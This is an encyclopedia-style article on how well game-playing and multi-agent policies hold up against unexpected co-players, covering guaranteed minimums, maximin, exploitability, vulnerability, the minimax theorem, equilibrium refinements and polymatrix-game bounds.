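# Robustness of multi-agent policies to unexpected and unseen opponents

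## What it means to guarantee a minimum against unknown opponents

Robustness to unexpected opponents, a topic in game theory and machine learning, concerns how well a decision-making agent performs when the agents around it behave differently from those its designers had in mind. Poker programs, bargaining software and self-driving cars all choose actions whose results depend on what others do. Designers compute or train such an agent against particular co-players, meaning the other agents in the same situation. A co-player is an opponent if its interests conflict with the agent's and a partner if they largely agree. In use, the agent meets other co-players, who may make mistakes, follow different habits or try to harm it. On a road, unexpected behavior can lead to a collision, so designers want to know the lowest payoff the agent can receive and which co-players that minimum holds against.

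### Games, policies and equilibria

A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In rock-paper-scissors, a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A policy, or strategy, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. A mixed policy spreads its probability over several actions, while a deterministic one always picks the same action in the same situation. Because mixed policies and often the game itself (through shuffled cards, for example) involve chance, all payoffs below are expected payoffs, meaning averages over chance. The expression u(π, σ) stands for the expected payoff of an agent with policy π when its co-players follow σ.

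Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game because whatever one player wins, the other loses. In a general-sum game, one player's gain need not be the other's loss, and their payoffs may rise or fall together, as when two drivers both gain from avoiding each other.

A best response is a policy that earns the most against given policies of the co-players. For example, always playing paper is the best response to somebody who always plays rock. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by changing only their own policy. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose each action with probability 1/3. The definition compares a player's policy with that player's alternatives while the other policies stay fixed, so it doesn't determine how the player fares if somebody else changes policy. Tennenholtz (2002),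 in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, objected that much of AI research used equilibrium analysis to predict how agents behave, which gives no guarantee to an agent that has to choose an action.

*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) describes a game in which two players each choose a or b. Each earns 1 if the choices match and 0 if they differ. Both playing a is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both playing b. Suppose one player learned a with a partner who played a, and another learned b with a partner who played b. When these two meet, both earn 0, even though each plays its part in an equilibrium.

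Separate learning of this kind is common, because many agents learn by self-play, that is, by playing copies of themselves. Self-play needs only a simulator and yields as much data as the designer can afford, and MacQueen and Wright credit it with superhuman play in several games, poker, Go and chess among them. It also means that the learner has met nobody except itself. The learning rule often belongs to a family known as no-regret learning. If πₜ is the learner's policy in round t and σₜ that of its co-players, the rule ensures that the following quantity approaches zero or less as the number of rounds T grows:

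(1/T) · max over fixed actions a of Σₜ [u(a, σₜ) − u(πₜ, σₜ)]

In the long run, no single fixed action would have earned more per round against the co-players the learner faced. When all players learn this way, the empirical distribution of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are joint distributions of play from which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action. Both properties concern the co-players present during training. MacQueen and Wright ask what happens when learning stops and the fixed policy faces new co-players.

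### The guaranteed minimum and the set S

Let S be a set of co-player policies. The guaranteed minimum of a policy π over S is

G(π, S) = min over σ in S of u(π, σ)

which is the lowest expected payoff that π can receive from any co-player in S. Every claim of robustness has this form, whether or not its author writes down S, and the number can change a great deal with S while the policy stays the same.

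In rock-paper-scissors, the minimum guaranteed by the policy "always rock" depends on the set of opponents S. If S contains every possible opponent, the worst one always plays paper, and the minimum is −1. If S contains only opponents who play no action more than half the time, the worst one splits its play equally between paper and rock, and the minimum rises to −1/2. If S is a sample of three opponents, one who always plays scissors, one who always plays rock and one who mixes evenly among all three actions, the minimum is 0. A designer who tested only on that sample would see a policy that never loses on average, even though its minimum against all possible opponents is the lowest the game allows.

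When S contains every possible behaviour, the guaranteed minimum is simple to calculate in principle. The payoff against a mixed policy is an average of the payoffs against its deterministic parts, so it cannot fall below the worst of them, and it is enough to check deterministic opponents. For games without hidden information, *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) finds the worst opponent in one pass through the tree of possible positions, from the last moves back to the first. But the tree can be too large for a full pass. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) puts the number of decision points in heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the two-player form of poker without fixed bet sizes, at about 10¹⁶⁰, which is far too many.

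A designer who has some idea of the co-player can settle for protecting the agent against policies near the expected one, which form an ambiguity set. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) proves a theorem of this type for an agent that trains to beat a particular victim. If the victim's policy during training is within a distance ε of its true policy, the agent's return falls short of the intended return by an amount of order √ε at most. This is weaker than a guaranteed minimum in the sense used here, because the agent can choose a new best policy for each victim in the set. A single fixed policy facing all of them can do no better and may do worse.

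S can also be defined using knowledge of the co-players' goals. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026) studies rules that restrict agents' actions to keep them from interfering with each other. The method first solves each agent's task as if that agent were alone. It then restricts all agents to actions that are optimal for their own tasks, and lets a single imaginary controller combine these actions to do the most damage to one chosen agent. The resulting robustness level is exact for this S, because it is achievable and the controller's plan proves that no higher level holds. This worst case covers harm that other agents happen to cause while pursuing their own tasks, but not deliberate harm.

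Much of the experimental literature tests policies against a sampled population of agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) separates the rules of a situation from the background population, and measures how one focal language-model agent performs as that population changes. Sampling is practical when nobody can list every possible behaviour. But a minimum over a sample describes only the agents in it, and applying it to a new agent requires assuming that the new agent resembles them.

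### Maximin, exploitability and vulnerability

Three standard quantities build on the guaranteed minimum. A maximin strategy, or security strategy, is a policy that solves

max over π of [min over all σ of u(π, σ)]

A maximin policy is one whose worst result is the best available, and that result is the player's security level. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move with probability 1/3 achieves the security level of 0. In the matching game of MacQueen and Wright, a player who chooses a and b with probability 1/2 each earns 1/2 whatever the partner does, and no other policy guarantees as much. This is less than the 1 that two partners earn when they agree on a convention. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) recounts the classic case for maximin play in zero-sum games, which rests on the guarantee alone and requires no belief that the opponent is rational.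 The paper also notes a long-standing concern that a player who faces a naive opponent may have to give up equilibrium play to profit from the opponent's flaws.

Exploitability applies to two-player zero-sum games. Such a game has a value v*, the payoff that the first player can secure and the second can hold the first down to (the minimax theorem, which belongs to the next section, establishes that it exists). With this value, *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines

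exploitability(π) = v* − min over all σ of u(π, σ)

or, in words, how far the policy's guaranteed minimum falls below what the best policy would guarantee. "Always rock" has exploitability 1. A player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each loses 1/4 per round to an opponent who always plays paper, and that is the worst case, so the exploitability is 1/4.

Papers normalise the figure differently. Schmid and *Approximate exploitability* add both players' shortfalls, a sum called NashConv, and divide by the number of players. If one player always plays rock and the other mixes evenly, their individual shortfalls are 1 and 0, and the average is 1/2. One can compute the sum without knowing v* because the two players' values cancel.

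Outside zero-sum games there is often no single value to measure against. MacQueen and Wright use the payoff in training instead. For player i in a set of policies s, with sᵢ the player's own part,

Vulᵢ(s, S) = uᵢ(s) − min over σ in S of uᵢ(sᵢ, σ)

A player's vulnerability is the most it can lose, compared with training, when new co-players from a set S replace the old ones. MacQueen and Wright suggest letting S include either all policies or, if one expects the newcomers to have learned through self-play, only the policies that self-play could produce. In the matching game, a player who learned a has a vulnerability of 1 under both choices, because self-play can produce b as easily as a. For some games with several players, MacQueen and Wright prove upper bounds on vulnerability that hold when the game's structure meets certain conditions.

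An agent can have low vulnerability and still have a low payoff. If it earns almost nothing both in training and against unknown opponents, its vulnerability is near zero, so vulnerability is informative only alongside the training payoff.

### Four ways a co-player can be unexpected

Some co-players make mistakes. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) tests equilibrium policies from different solution algorithms against opponents who fold or call too often in Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. The policies all earn the same against a perfect opponent, but their earnings differ by modest amounts against a flawed one. On two small matrix games, one of the two policies compared did better against 17 of 25 deviations, and the other did better against the rest. In a zero-sum game, an opponent's error cannot push a maximin player below the security level, so it affects only how much the player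 earns above that level. In a cooperative game, where partners share one payoff, a partner's error lowers the payoff for both.

A co-player can also be fully competent but follow a different equilibrium or convention, as in the matching game. MacQueen and Wright cite full-scale cases. Agents from self-play runs that differ only in their random seed can do dramatically worse together than each does with copies of itself. DORA, a program that learned the no-negotiation variant of the board game Diplomacy by self-play, does well against copies of itself but poorly against human-like agents.

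A guarantee can also fail when co-players have different goals from those the designer assumed. The guarantee in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* covers every combination of actions that serve the agents' stated tasks. If a warehouse robot is heading for a different shelf from the one in its stated task, its best route may include moves that the calculation ruled out. In that case the guarantee no longer holds, even though the robot is neither malfunctioning nor adversarial.

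Finally, somebody may build a co-player to defeat this particular agent. *ROMAX* (2021) tests this case in a pursuit game by training the prey, freezing its policy, and then training new predators to exploit it. Among the methods compared, ROMAX produced the prey that kept the highest return. The experiment approximates the "min" in the formula by training opponents, which may miss the worst one, so the prey's return against these predators is only an upper bound on its guaranteed minimum over all opponent behaviour.

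### The worst case and the average

A designer may have to choose between a good average over a population of opponents and a good guaranteed minimum. Schmid describes two chess moves. One wins a pawn whatever the reply. The other wins a rook after almost every reply but loses the queen after one particular reply. The table uses the conventional piece values (pawn 1, rook 5, queen 9) and assumes the opponent has ten equally likely replies.

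| Policy | Payoff after nine of the replies | Payoff after the tenth | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe move | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Risky move | +5 | −9 | +3.6 | −9 |

The risky move has a higher average but a much lower minimum. Its advantage also depends on the opponent. If the opponent finds the tenth reply with probability p, the risky move averages 5 − 14p, which exceeds 1 only when p is below 2/7. That may well be true of beginners, but a strong player finds the reply every time.

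Neither exploitability nor results against a pool of opponents is enough by itself. As Schmid points out, a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, even though the first is clearly better. Results against a pool depend on who is in it. If agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, changing the mix of opponents can reverse the ranking.

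Published evaluations mostly report averages. *PopGen* (2026) compares the team reward that cooperative agents earn with their training partners and with held-out partners, which were not used in training. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, an agent trained by self-play averaged 133.8 with training partners and 63.4 with held-out ones. An agent trained with a population of partners by fictitious co-play (FCP) averaged 157.3 and 40.5, respectively. The spread over the five runs is about as large as the averages, so the size of these drops is uncertain. In level-based foraging, where agents gather items on a grid, the self-play agent did no worse with held-out partners (0.81) than with training partners (0.78). The loss appears to depend on the game as well as the training method.

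An average win rate can also hide which opponents a policy loses to. In *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), language models write and revise strategies for adversarial games, and the finished strategies play five opponents from the development phase and five held-out ones. With the same underlying model, the method ShinkaEvolve had a mean win rate of 0.780 against the development opponents but a much lower one against the held-out opponents, while the method FAMOU had the smallest gap between the two groups. FAMOU won more than 70% of its games against eight of the ten opponents. A user who expects to face one of the other two will care more about the win rate against that opponent than about the mean.

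Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) argue in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* that designers of agents that work alongside people cannot rely on average reward to measure robustness. They borrow the unit test from software engineering. The designer looks for unusual but possible partner behaviour and unusual situations, then checks case by case whether the agent responds sensibly. They tested three proposals for making Overcooked agents more robust this way and found effects that the average reward generally did not reveal. Here S is a short list of cases that the designer thought of and chose because they are likely to go wrong, and passing the tests gives a guarantee only for those cases.

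## Two-player zero-sum games, where equilibrium play carries a guarantee

In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent can hurt the agent only by helping itself, so the worst possible opponent is the one that plays best for itself. Equilibrium analysis already assumes such an opponent, so a Nash policy guarantees a minimum expected payoff against every opponent, including those nobody had seen when the designers computed the policy.

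### The minimax theorem

If the agent has to announce its policy before the opponent chooses one, it can guarantee its security level, also called its maximin value. If the opponent has to announce first, the agent earns the minimax value, which is the lowest maximum payoff that any opponent policy σ allows. Choosing second never hurts, so the maximin value can't exceed the minimax value, but it can be lower. In rock-paper-scissors with only deterministic policies, whoever announces first loses every round, so the maximin value is −1 and the minimax value is 1.

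John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the gap closes in every finite two-player zero-sum game once players may mix their actions:

max over π of [min over σ of u(π, σ)] = min over σ of [max over π of u(π, σ)] = v

The common number v is the value of the game. A player loses nothing by announcing a maximin policy, as long as the opponent can't see the randomly drawn action in advance.

To see what this means for a Nash policy, take an equilibrium (π\*, σ\*) and let w = u(π\*, σ\*) be the agent's payoff in it. The opponent gains nothing by leaving σ\*. Since the opponent's gains are the agent's losses, no other policy can push the agent below w:

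u(π\*, σ) ≥ w for every σ

The agent gains nothing by leaving π\* either:

u(π, σ\*) ≤ w for every π

Because π\* secures w, the maximin value is at least w. Because σ\* holds every policy of the agent to at most w, the minimax value is at most w. The two values are equal, so both are w, and w = v. Therefore u(π\*, σ) ≥ v for every σ, however the opponent arrived at it and even if the opponent has studied π\*.

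Schmid also proves the converse, that any two maximin policies form an equilibrium. The payoff is therefore still v when an agent and its opponent take their policies from different equilibria. In the matching game, players who had learned different equilibria earned nothing, but that problem disappears here, at least for the guarantee. If an agent has optimal policies for both seats and plays each equally often, as poker players do when the blinds alternate, its expected total can't be negative.

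### Approximate equilibria

Computed policies are rarely exact. In an ε-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by changing only their own policy. Let (π, σ) be such a pair, and let w now be what it pays the agent. The guaranteed minimum of π can fall below v for two reasons, each of which costs at most ε:

1. The pair itself may pay less than v. A maximin policy would earn at least v against σ, and the agent can't gain more than ε by switching to it, so w ≥ v − ε.
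2. A new opponent may reply better than σ does. The opponent can't gain more than ε by leaving σ, so u(π, σ′) ≥ w − ε for every σ′.

Together these give u(π, σ′) ≥ v − 2ε. The bound can't be improved in general. Suppose one action gives the agent 0 whatever the opponent does, and the other gives −1 or −2, at the opponent's choice. The game's value is 0. If the agent takes the second action and the opponent chooses −1, either could gain exactly 1 by switching. The pair is therefore a 1-equilibrium, and the agent's guaranteed minimum is −2, which equals v − 2ε.

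Under Schmid's formula for an ε-equilibrium, each policy falls short of the game value v by at most ε, so its guarantee is v − ε. If a paper instead reports exploitability averaged over the two players, one player's shortfall can be up to twice the reported figure.

The same two steps explain why no-regret self-play is useful in these games. If each player's average regret is at most ε after some number of rounds, the average of the agent's policies over those rounds guarantees at least v − 2ε. This guarantee is for the average policy, and the latest one may be much worse. In games with several moves, Schmid warns against simply averaging the action probabilities at each decision point, because that ignores how likely each policy was to reach that point.

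### Equal treatment of strong and weak opponents

Uniform play in rock-paper-scissors shows how little the guarantee can amount to. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the uniform policy draws with rock, wins with paper and loses with scissors, each a third of the time:

(1/3)·0 + (1/3)·1 + (1/3)·(−1) = 0

The calculation also gives 0 for paper and scissors, so the policy earns 0 per round on average against any mixture of the three. If an opponent has played rock for a thousand rounds, the policy still averages 0 per round, while "always paper" would earn 1. An agent has to leave equilibrium to earn that extra payoff, and a policy that leans towards paper loses on average to scissors.

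A Nash policy earns more than the game's value v only when the opponent plays an action that isn't a best response to it. Rock-paper-scissors has no such action, because all three are equally good replies to the Nash policy, which is uniform play. Poker has many, such as folding an unbeatable hand, and different Nash policies can gain different amounts from them.

### Mistakes that an equilibrium policy can waste

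*Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2006) illustrates the difference with a card game called Guess-the-Ace. A dealer shuffles a standard 52-card deck. Player 1 may then end the game with no money changing hands. Otherwise, Player 1 offers Player 2 $1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card is the ace of spades.

Player 1 can only lose by making the offer, so in equilibrium the game ends immediately and its value is 0. Player 2 never gets to guess, so any guess is compatible with equilibrium. A policy that guesses "the ace" and one that guesses "not the ace" are therefore both Nash policies with the same guaranteed minimum. But if Player 1 makes the offer by mistake, guessing "not the ace" earns about $981 on average (51/52 of $1,000), while guessing "the ace" earns about $19.

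When Miltersen and Sørensen solved the game with Gambit, a game theory software tool, its standard linear-programming method returned the bad policy, which guesses the ace. The method finds a policy that secures the value of the game, but does not favor one that can earn more.

The other example is a version of three-card poker with an added raise. One player holds the ace, the highest card, and checks. The opponent bets, sometimes as a bluff with the queen. The computed policy then calls, although it can't lose and a raise might win another dollar. A sensible opponent would fold to the raise, so raising gains nothing in the worst case. By calling, the policy gives up the chance that the opponent will make a mistake, whereas in Guess-the-Ace it fails to exploit one the opponent has already made.

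Two simple fixes are not enough. The first, subgame perfection, requires optimal play in every part of the game that can stand alone. This works when players can see the whole position, but in Guess-the-Ace the guesser doesn't know the top card, and no part of the game stands alone. The second is to delete dominated actions, those that do worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does. This removes the silly guess in the original game, but it fails if Player 1 can also hand over $1,000 after a wrong guess, because Player 2 might then hope that Player 1 will give the money only to those who guess the ace.

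### Refinements and what they assume about errors

Reinhard Selten's solution, published in 1975, assumes that every player's hand trembles, so each player takes every action at each of their decision points with at least some small probability ε. A limit of Nash equilibria of these restricted games as ε shrinks to zero is called a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, or an extensive-form perfect equilibrium to distinguish this sequential version from others.

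In Guess-the-Ace, Player 1 now makes the offer with probability at least ε. Guessing "not the ace" is worth at least $962·ε more to Player 2 than guessing "the ace", so Player 2 chooses it with the highest probability the rules allow. The difference in payoff vanishes as ε shrinks, but Player 2's preference stays the same. In the limit, Player 1 never makes the offer, but Player 2's strategy is still to guess "not the ace" if it is made.

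Selten's players also allow for their own future mistakes, which can make them too cautious. Suppose an agent can either stop and earn 1 or continue to another decision of its own. At that decision, the wrong action earns 0, and the right action earns 1 against an opponent who plays correctly and 1.5 against one who errs. If everyone errs with probability ε, continuing is worth (1 − ε)(1 + 0.5ε), which is less than 1, so the agent stops. But an agent that continues and then acts correctly earns at least 1, and earns 1.5 if the opponent errs.

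Quasi-perfect equilibrium, which Eric van Damme introduced in 1984, avoids this. *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (Blume and Meier, 2019) describes it as an equilibrium in which each player allows for small errors in the other players' strategies but not in their own. In the example, continuing is then worth 1 + 0.5ε, so the agent continues. A quasi-perfect policy is never weakly dominated, meaning that no alternative does at least as well against every opponent and better against some. Extensive-form perfection does not guarantee this. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium for an n-player extensive form game of perfect recall* (Etessami, 2014) recounts Jean-François Mertens's example of a game with a dominant-strategy equilibrium that is not extensive-form perfect.

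A computer program that carries out its policy exactly has even less reason to plan for its own mistakes. In *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines* (2021), Farina and Sandholm therefore assume that only the opponent makes mistakes. In their one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium, the agent plays a best response to an opponent who makes every possible mistake with some small probability, in the limit as that probability goes to zero. They prove that every such equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, so the agent keeps its guaranteed minimum of v, and that one exists in every two-player zero-sum game in which players don't forget what they have done and seen. Outside zero-sum games, the concept can fail to rule out an opponent's empty threats.

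All three refinements select the sensible guess in Guess-the-Ace. They also favour raising with the ace over calling, since the opponent might call the raise by mistake.

How the small probabilities are set can affect the quality of the resulting strategy. For quasi-perfect equilibrium, the usual method requires each sequence of k actions by the same player to have probability at least εᵏ. Farina and Sandholm show that a simpler rule, with the same minimum ε for every sequence, can produce an irrational strategy. In their example, a player who has made a bad move can continue well or badly. Both continuations must have probability at least ε, so the player keeps the bad move as rare as possible by giving each exactly ε. The split stays equal as ε shrinks, so in the limit the player chooses a clearly inferior action half the time after the bad move.

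Even a quasi-perfect policy can respond poorly to an error. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which Player 1 secretly chooses heads or tails and Player 2 wins $1 for guessing correctly. Player 1 may also give Player 2 $1 before the guess, which is plainly a mistake. If Player 2 still guesses heads or tails with equal probability after a gift, Player 2 earns $1.50 on average, including the gift. But in one quasi-perfect equilibrium, Player 2 always guesses heads after a gift, and so earns only $1 when Player 1 chose tails. The definition permits this because Player 1 might make the mistake mostly after choosing heads.

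Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) rules out always guessing heads after a gift, because it assumes that mistakes that lose more are much rarer. If Player 2 always guesses heads after a gift, Player 1 loses more by giving a dollar and choosing heads than by giving a dollar and choosing tails. Player 1 should therefore mostly choose tails when giving a gift, which makes it wrong for Player 2 to guess heads.

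Ganzfried (2022), in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, objects to the assumption that an opponent who has made one mistake might make any other. He instead considers only errors consistent with the actions the agent has observed, and otherwise treats the opponent as rational. The agent computes a new policy after each unexpected action, and each of these policies is still part of a Nash equilibrium. Which assumption suits a given opponent is an empirical question, since a tired poker player and a program with a bug probably make different kinds of mistakes.

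### What refinement costs and what it gains

In theory, equilibrium refinements can be computed efficiently. *Sequential irrationality and perfect equilibria* (Farina, 2024) lists Nash, quasi-perfect and extensive-form perfect equilibria as all computable in polynomial time in two-player zero-sum games, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the game's size. Zhang and colleagues show that a proper equilibrium of a sequential game is also no harder to compute, in this theoretical sense, than a Nash equilibrium.

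Computing these solutions is harder in practice because solvers have to work with extremely small probabilities. The leading algorithm picks a value of ε, solves the restricted game and checks whether the form of the solution would stay the same if ε went to zero. If it wouldn't, the algorithm tries a smaller ε. Farina and Sandholm ran it with 1,000-digit numbers. In the one-sided version, ε affects only the quantity to maximise, not the constraints, which makes the calculation faster and more stable. The table gives some of their running times. Leduc is a small form of poker, and the river endgame is the last betting round of a hand from the match in which the program Libratus beat professional players.

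| Game | Player | One-sided quasi-perfect | Quasi-perfect | Extensive-form perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, 13 ranks | 1 | 8 s | 43 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Leduc poker, 13 ranks | 2 | 17 s | 39 s | 1 min 42 s |
| Liar's dice | 1 | 27 s | 2 min 18 s | 11 min 2 s |
| Liar's dice | 2 | 28 s | 2 min | 10 min 25 s |
| River endgame | 1 | 19 min 36 s | failed | failed |
| River endgame | 2 | 10 min 14 s | 11 min 52 s | failed |

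The paper reports a gain of roughly four to five times over ordinary quasi-perfect equilibrium, though the ratio ranges from about 1.2 to 5 across all its games. Computing any refined policy still took roughly 10 to 100 times longer than computing an unrefined one with commercial software.

To measure the benefit, Farina and Sandholm collected the policies that a self-play algorithm passed through on its way to equilibrium and used them as flawed opponents. Against these opponents, the one-sided policies generally earned more than Nash policies from two commercial solvers. There were exceptions, notably in Liar's dice, where an unrefined policy sometimes happened to suit the opponent's errors better. The opponents all came from one learning algorithm, and Farina and Sandholm call the comparison a first smoke test and say it doesn't prove an advantage against people.

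### Conditions of the guarantee

Everything so far assumes that the agent's model of the game is correct. In some versions of rock-paper-scissors, a player can also choose "well", which beats rock and scissors and loses to paper. An agent that doesn't know this and plays the usual three actions evenly loses an average of 1/3 per round to an opponent who always chooses well. Poker programs run a similar risk when they compute a policy for a simplified game with only a few bet sizes. Farina and Sandholm did this to make the river endgame manageable, so the guarantee covers only opponents who keep to those bets.

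Errors in the model's payoffs do more limited damage. If the model misstates each outcome by at most δ, an exact maximin policy for the model guarantees at least v − 2δ in the real game, by the same reasoning as for an ε-equilibrium. The agent doesn't need to know the opponent's motives, however, because a policy that secures v against every σ does so whether the opponent is trying to win, confused or spiteful.

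The guarantee also concerns expected payoff, and actual results vary around it. Over 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the total payoff of uniform play has a standard deviation of about 8, so a player using this optimal policy will finish 10 or more points behind about one time in eight. This matters little to someone who plays thousands of rounds for small stakes, but an expected payoff of v may be poor protection for an agent that plays once and must not lose.

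Finally, the policy has to be close to equilibrium, and in large games nobody can measure exactly how close it is. Excellent results against familiar opponents don't show that it is close, since some superhuman Go programs lose to specially trained adversaries. Many poker programs start from a rough policy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and recalculate parts of it during play. The recalculation uses an auxiliary game designed so that the new policy is no more exploitable than the blueprint, but the new policy can still be highly exploitable if the blueprint is.

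*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) gives a small example in which one player secretly chooses heads or tails, and the agent earns 1 for guessing correctly, 0 for guessing wrong and −1 for forfeiting. The game's value is 1/2, which the agent secures by guessing heads or tails with equal probability. A blueprint that forfeits half the time and otherwise guesses heads guarantees only −1/2. The blueprint is still a Nash equilibrium in one common type of auxiliary game, even though forfeiting is pointless. Solving another type gives a strategy that guesses heads with probability 3/4 and tails with probability 1/4, which guarantees 1/4.

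Kubíček and colleagues address this with another form of trembling. They require the opponent to enter each part of the auxiliary game with some small probability, so the agent has to play sensibly there. In their experiments on standard benchmark games, this consistently beat unrefined solutions and in some cases cut the exploitability of the overall policy by more than half, with little extra computation. The method helps even against a perfectly rational opponent because it corrects the agent's own errors.

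## Several players or mixed interests, where equilibrium play loses its guarantee

A Nash policy's guarantee in two-player zero-sum games depends on having a single opponent whose payoff is the exact negative of the agent's. With two or more opponents, or a co-player whose interests partly agree with the agent's, an equilibrium policy can earn far less than its equilibrium payoff.

### Equilibria that do not fit together

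In the matching game of MacQueen and Wright, two players earn 1 each if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Both playing action a is an equilibrium, and if one player leaves it, both payoffs fall from 1 to 0. In a zero-sum game, the first player's loss would be the other's gain. The equilibrium condition limits what a co-player can gain by leaving, but not how much it can harm the agent if it accepts a loss itself.

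A partner that learned b in a separate training run causes the same harm as a careless or hostile one. The even mix is also an equilibrium policy and guarantees 1/2 against every partner, but the two equilibria with higher payoffs offer no protection.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) show in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that an equilibrium payoff is never below a player's security level. A player's equilibrium policy is a best response to the co-player's, so it earns at least as much against that co-player as a maximin policy would, and a maximin policy earns at least the security level against anybody. But the equilibrium policy has this guarantee only when both players follow the same equilibrium. In one of their examples, each player has a security level of 2, and the game has two equilibria, which pay (4, 2) and (3, 5). Players who follow different equilibria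 both earn 0. If each player picks one of its two equilibrium policies at random, each earns 1.75 on average, which is less than its security level.

### Coordination that disappears after training

Agents from the same training run can also fail to reproduce their training payoff. No-regret self-play leads to coarse correlated equilibria, in which the players' actions may depend on one another, as drivers' actions do at a traffic light. In self-play, the shared history of past rounds can coordinate the agents just as well. New co-players don't share that history. The deployed agent uses its marginal policy, which is how often it chose each action in training, averaged over whatever the others were doing.

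MacQueen and Wright illustrate the loss with the following game, where the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Column plays a | Column plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays a | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Row plays b | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |

Suppose that in training both players choose a together half the time and b together the other half. Each earns 1/2 on average. If the column player kept playing this way, the row player would earn 0 by always playing a and −1/2 by always playing b. Neither improves on 1/2, and the same is true for the column player, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

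Now each player uses its marginal policy, choosing a or b with equal probability and independently of the other. All four cells become equally likely, and each player earns

(1 − 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = −1/4

The row player could now do better by always playing a, which earns 0, so the two marginal policies are not an equilibrium, even though both come from the same training run.

This affects how to read vulnerability figures, which measure the most a player can lose when new co-players replace the old ones. MacQueen and Wright calculate vulnerability from the marginal policies, which give the row player −1/4 in this game. The row player's worst partner always plays b, which lowers the payoff to −1/2, so the vulnerability is 1/4. But the row player earned 1/2 during training, so its total loss is 1. A developer who starts from the training payoff has to count the 3/4 lost with correlation as well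 as the vulnerability.

### Two opponents against one

With three players, equilibrium play can fail even if the payoffs always sum to zero and the players' actions are uncorrelated. MacQueen and Wright show this with a game called Offense-Defense. Player 0 either relaxes or defends, while players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or the other attacker. An attack on player 0 takes β from player 0 if it relaxes and nothing if it defends. If player 1 attacks player 2 while player 2 attacks player 0, player 1 takes β from player 2, and the same applies with the roles reversed. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, or both attack player 0, no payoff passes between them.

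Suppose player 0 relaxes while players 1 and 2 attack each other. Everybody earns 0, and this is a Nash equilibrium. Player 1 could take β from player 0 by attacking it, but would lose β to player 2. Player 2 is in the same position, and player 0 has no reason to defend because nobody is attacking it.

If players 1 and 2 both attack player 0, however, neither is exposed to the other. Each earns β and player 0 loses 2β, so player 0's vulnerability is 2β. Both attackers gain from the joint move, so they need not be irrational or spiteful to make it. A Nash equilibrium doesn't prevent this, because it rules out only profitable changes by one player at a time.

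The simple remedy in this game is for player 0 to defend. Defending guarantees a payoff of 0, the same as in the equilibrium, and is never worse than relaxing, so a refinement that excludes weakly dominated policies would select it. The matching game has no such remedy, because a is better against some partners and b is better against others.

### Games that split into pairs

MacQueen and Wright then ask which games with several players keep something like the two-player guarantee. They start from polymatrix games, in which every pair of players plays its own two-player game. Each player uses one policy in all its pairwise games, and its payoff is the sum of the results. In a constant-sum polymatrix game, such as Offense-Defense, all players' payoffs always add up to the same number. An earlier result by Yang Cai and colleagues lets us treat each pairwise game as constant-sum too.

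In these games, losing the correlation does no harm. Each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each involve only one co-player, so a player who commits to one action earns the same on average whether or not the others' actions are correlated. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player can gain by committing to one action, so each earns at least as much as it would if all players followed their marginal policies independently. Since the payoffs add up to the same constant in both cases, the marginal policies must give each player the same average payoff as in training, and they therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

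Offense-Defense shows that this equilibrium may still be unsafe. Player 0 can relax only because player 2 deters player 1 from attacking. In the pairwise game between players 0 and 1, player 1 would gain β by attacking. MacQueen and Wright rule this out with a condition called subgame stability. A set of policies is γ-subgame stable if no player can gain more than γ in any pairwise game (a "subgame") by changing policy. In the Offense-Defense equilibrium, γ is β.

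Few real games split exactly into games between pairs of players, so a second number, δ, measures how far a game is from doing so. A game has distance δ if some constant-sum polymatrix game matches each player's payoff to within δ, whatever the players do. Every finite game has such a δ, but it may be too large to be useful.

For a game with n players, the vulnerability of a policy learned by no-regret self-play then satisfies

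Vulᵢ ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ

even if S, the set of policies that new co-players may follow, contains every possible one. The proof has three steps.

1. Replace the real payoffs with those of the approximating polymatrix game. The starting payoff and the worst-case payoff can each change by at most δ, which accounts for the 2δ.
2. In the approximating game, the agent's payoff is a sum over n − 1 pairwise games, and each co-player affects only one of them. The worst total is therefore the sum of the worst results in each pairwise game, and co-players can do no extra damage by coordinating.
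3. Each pairwise game is constant-sum, so the agent loses exactly what the co-player gains by changing policy. Subgame stability limits that gain to γ.

The approximation can also change the gain from a deviation by up to 2δ, and separating the correlated policies can multiply that error by n. The theorem therefore requires every 2nδ-equilibrium of the approximating game, not only every exact equilibrium, to be γ-subgame stable.

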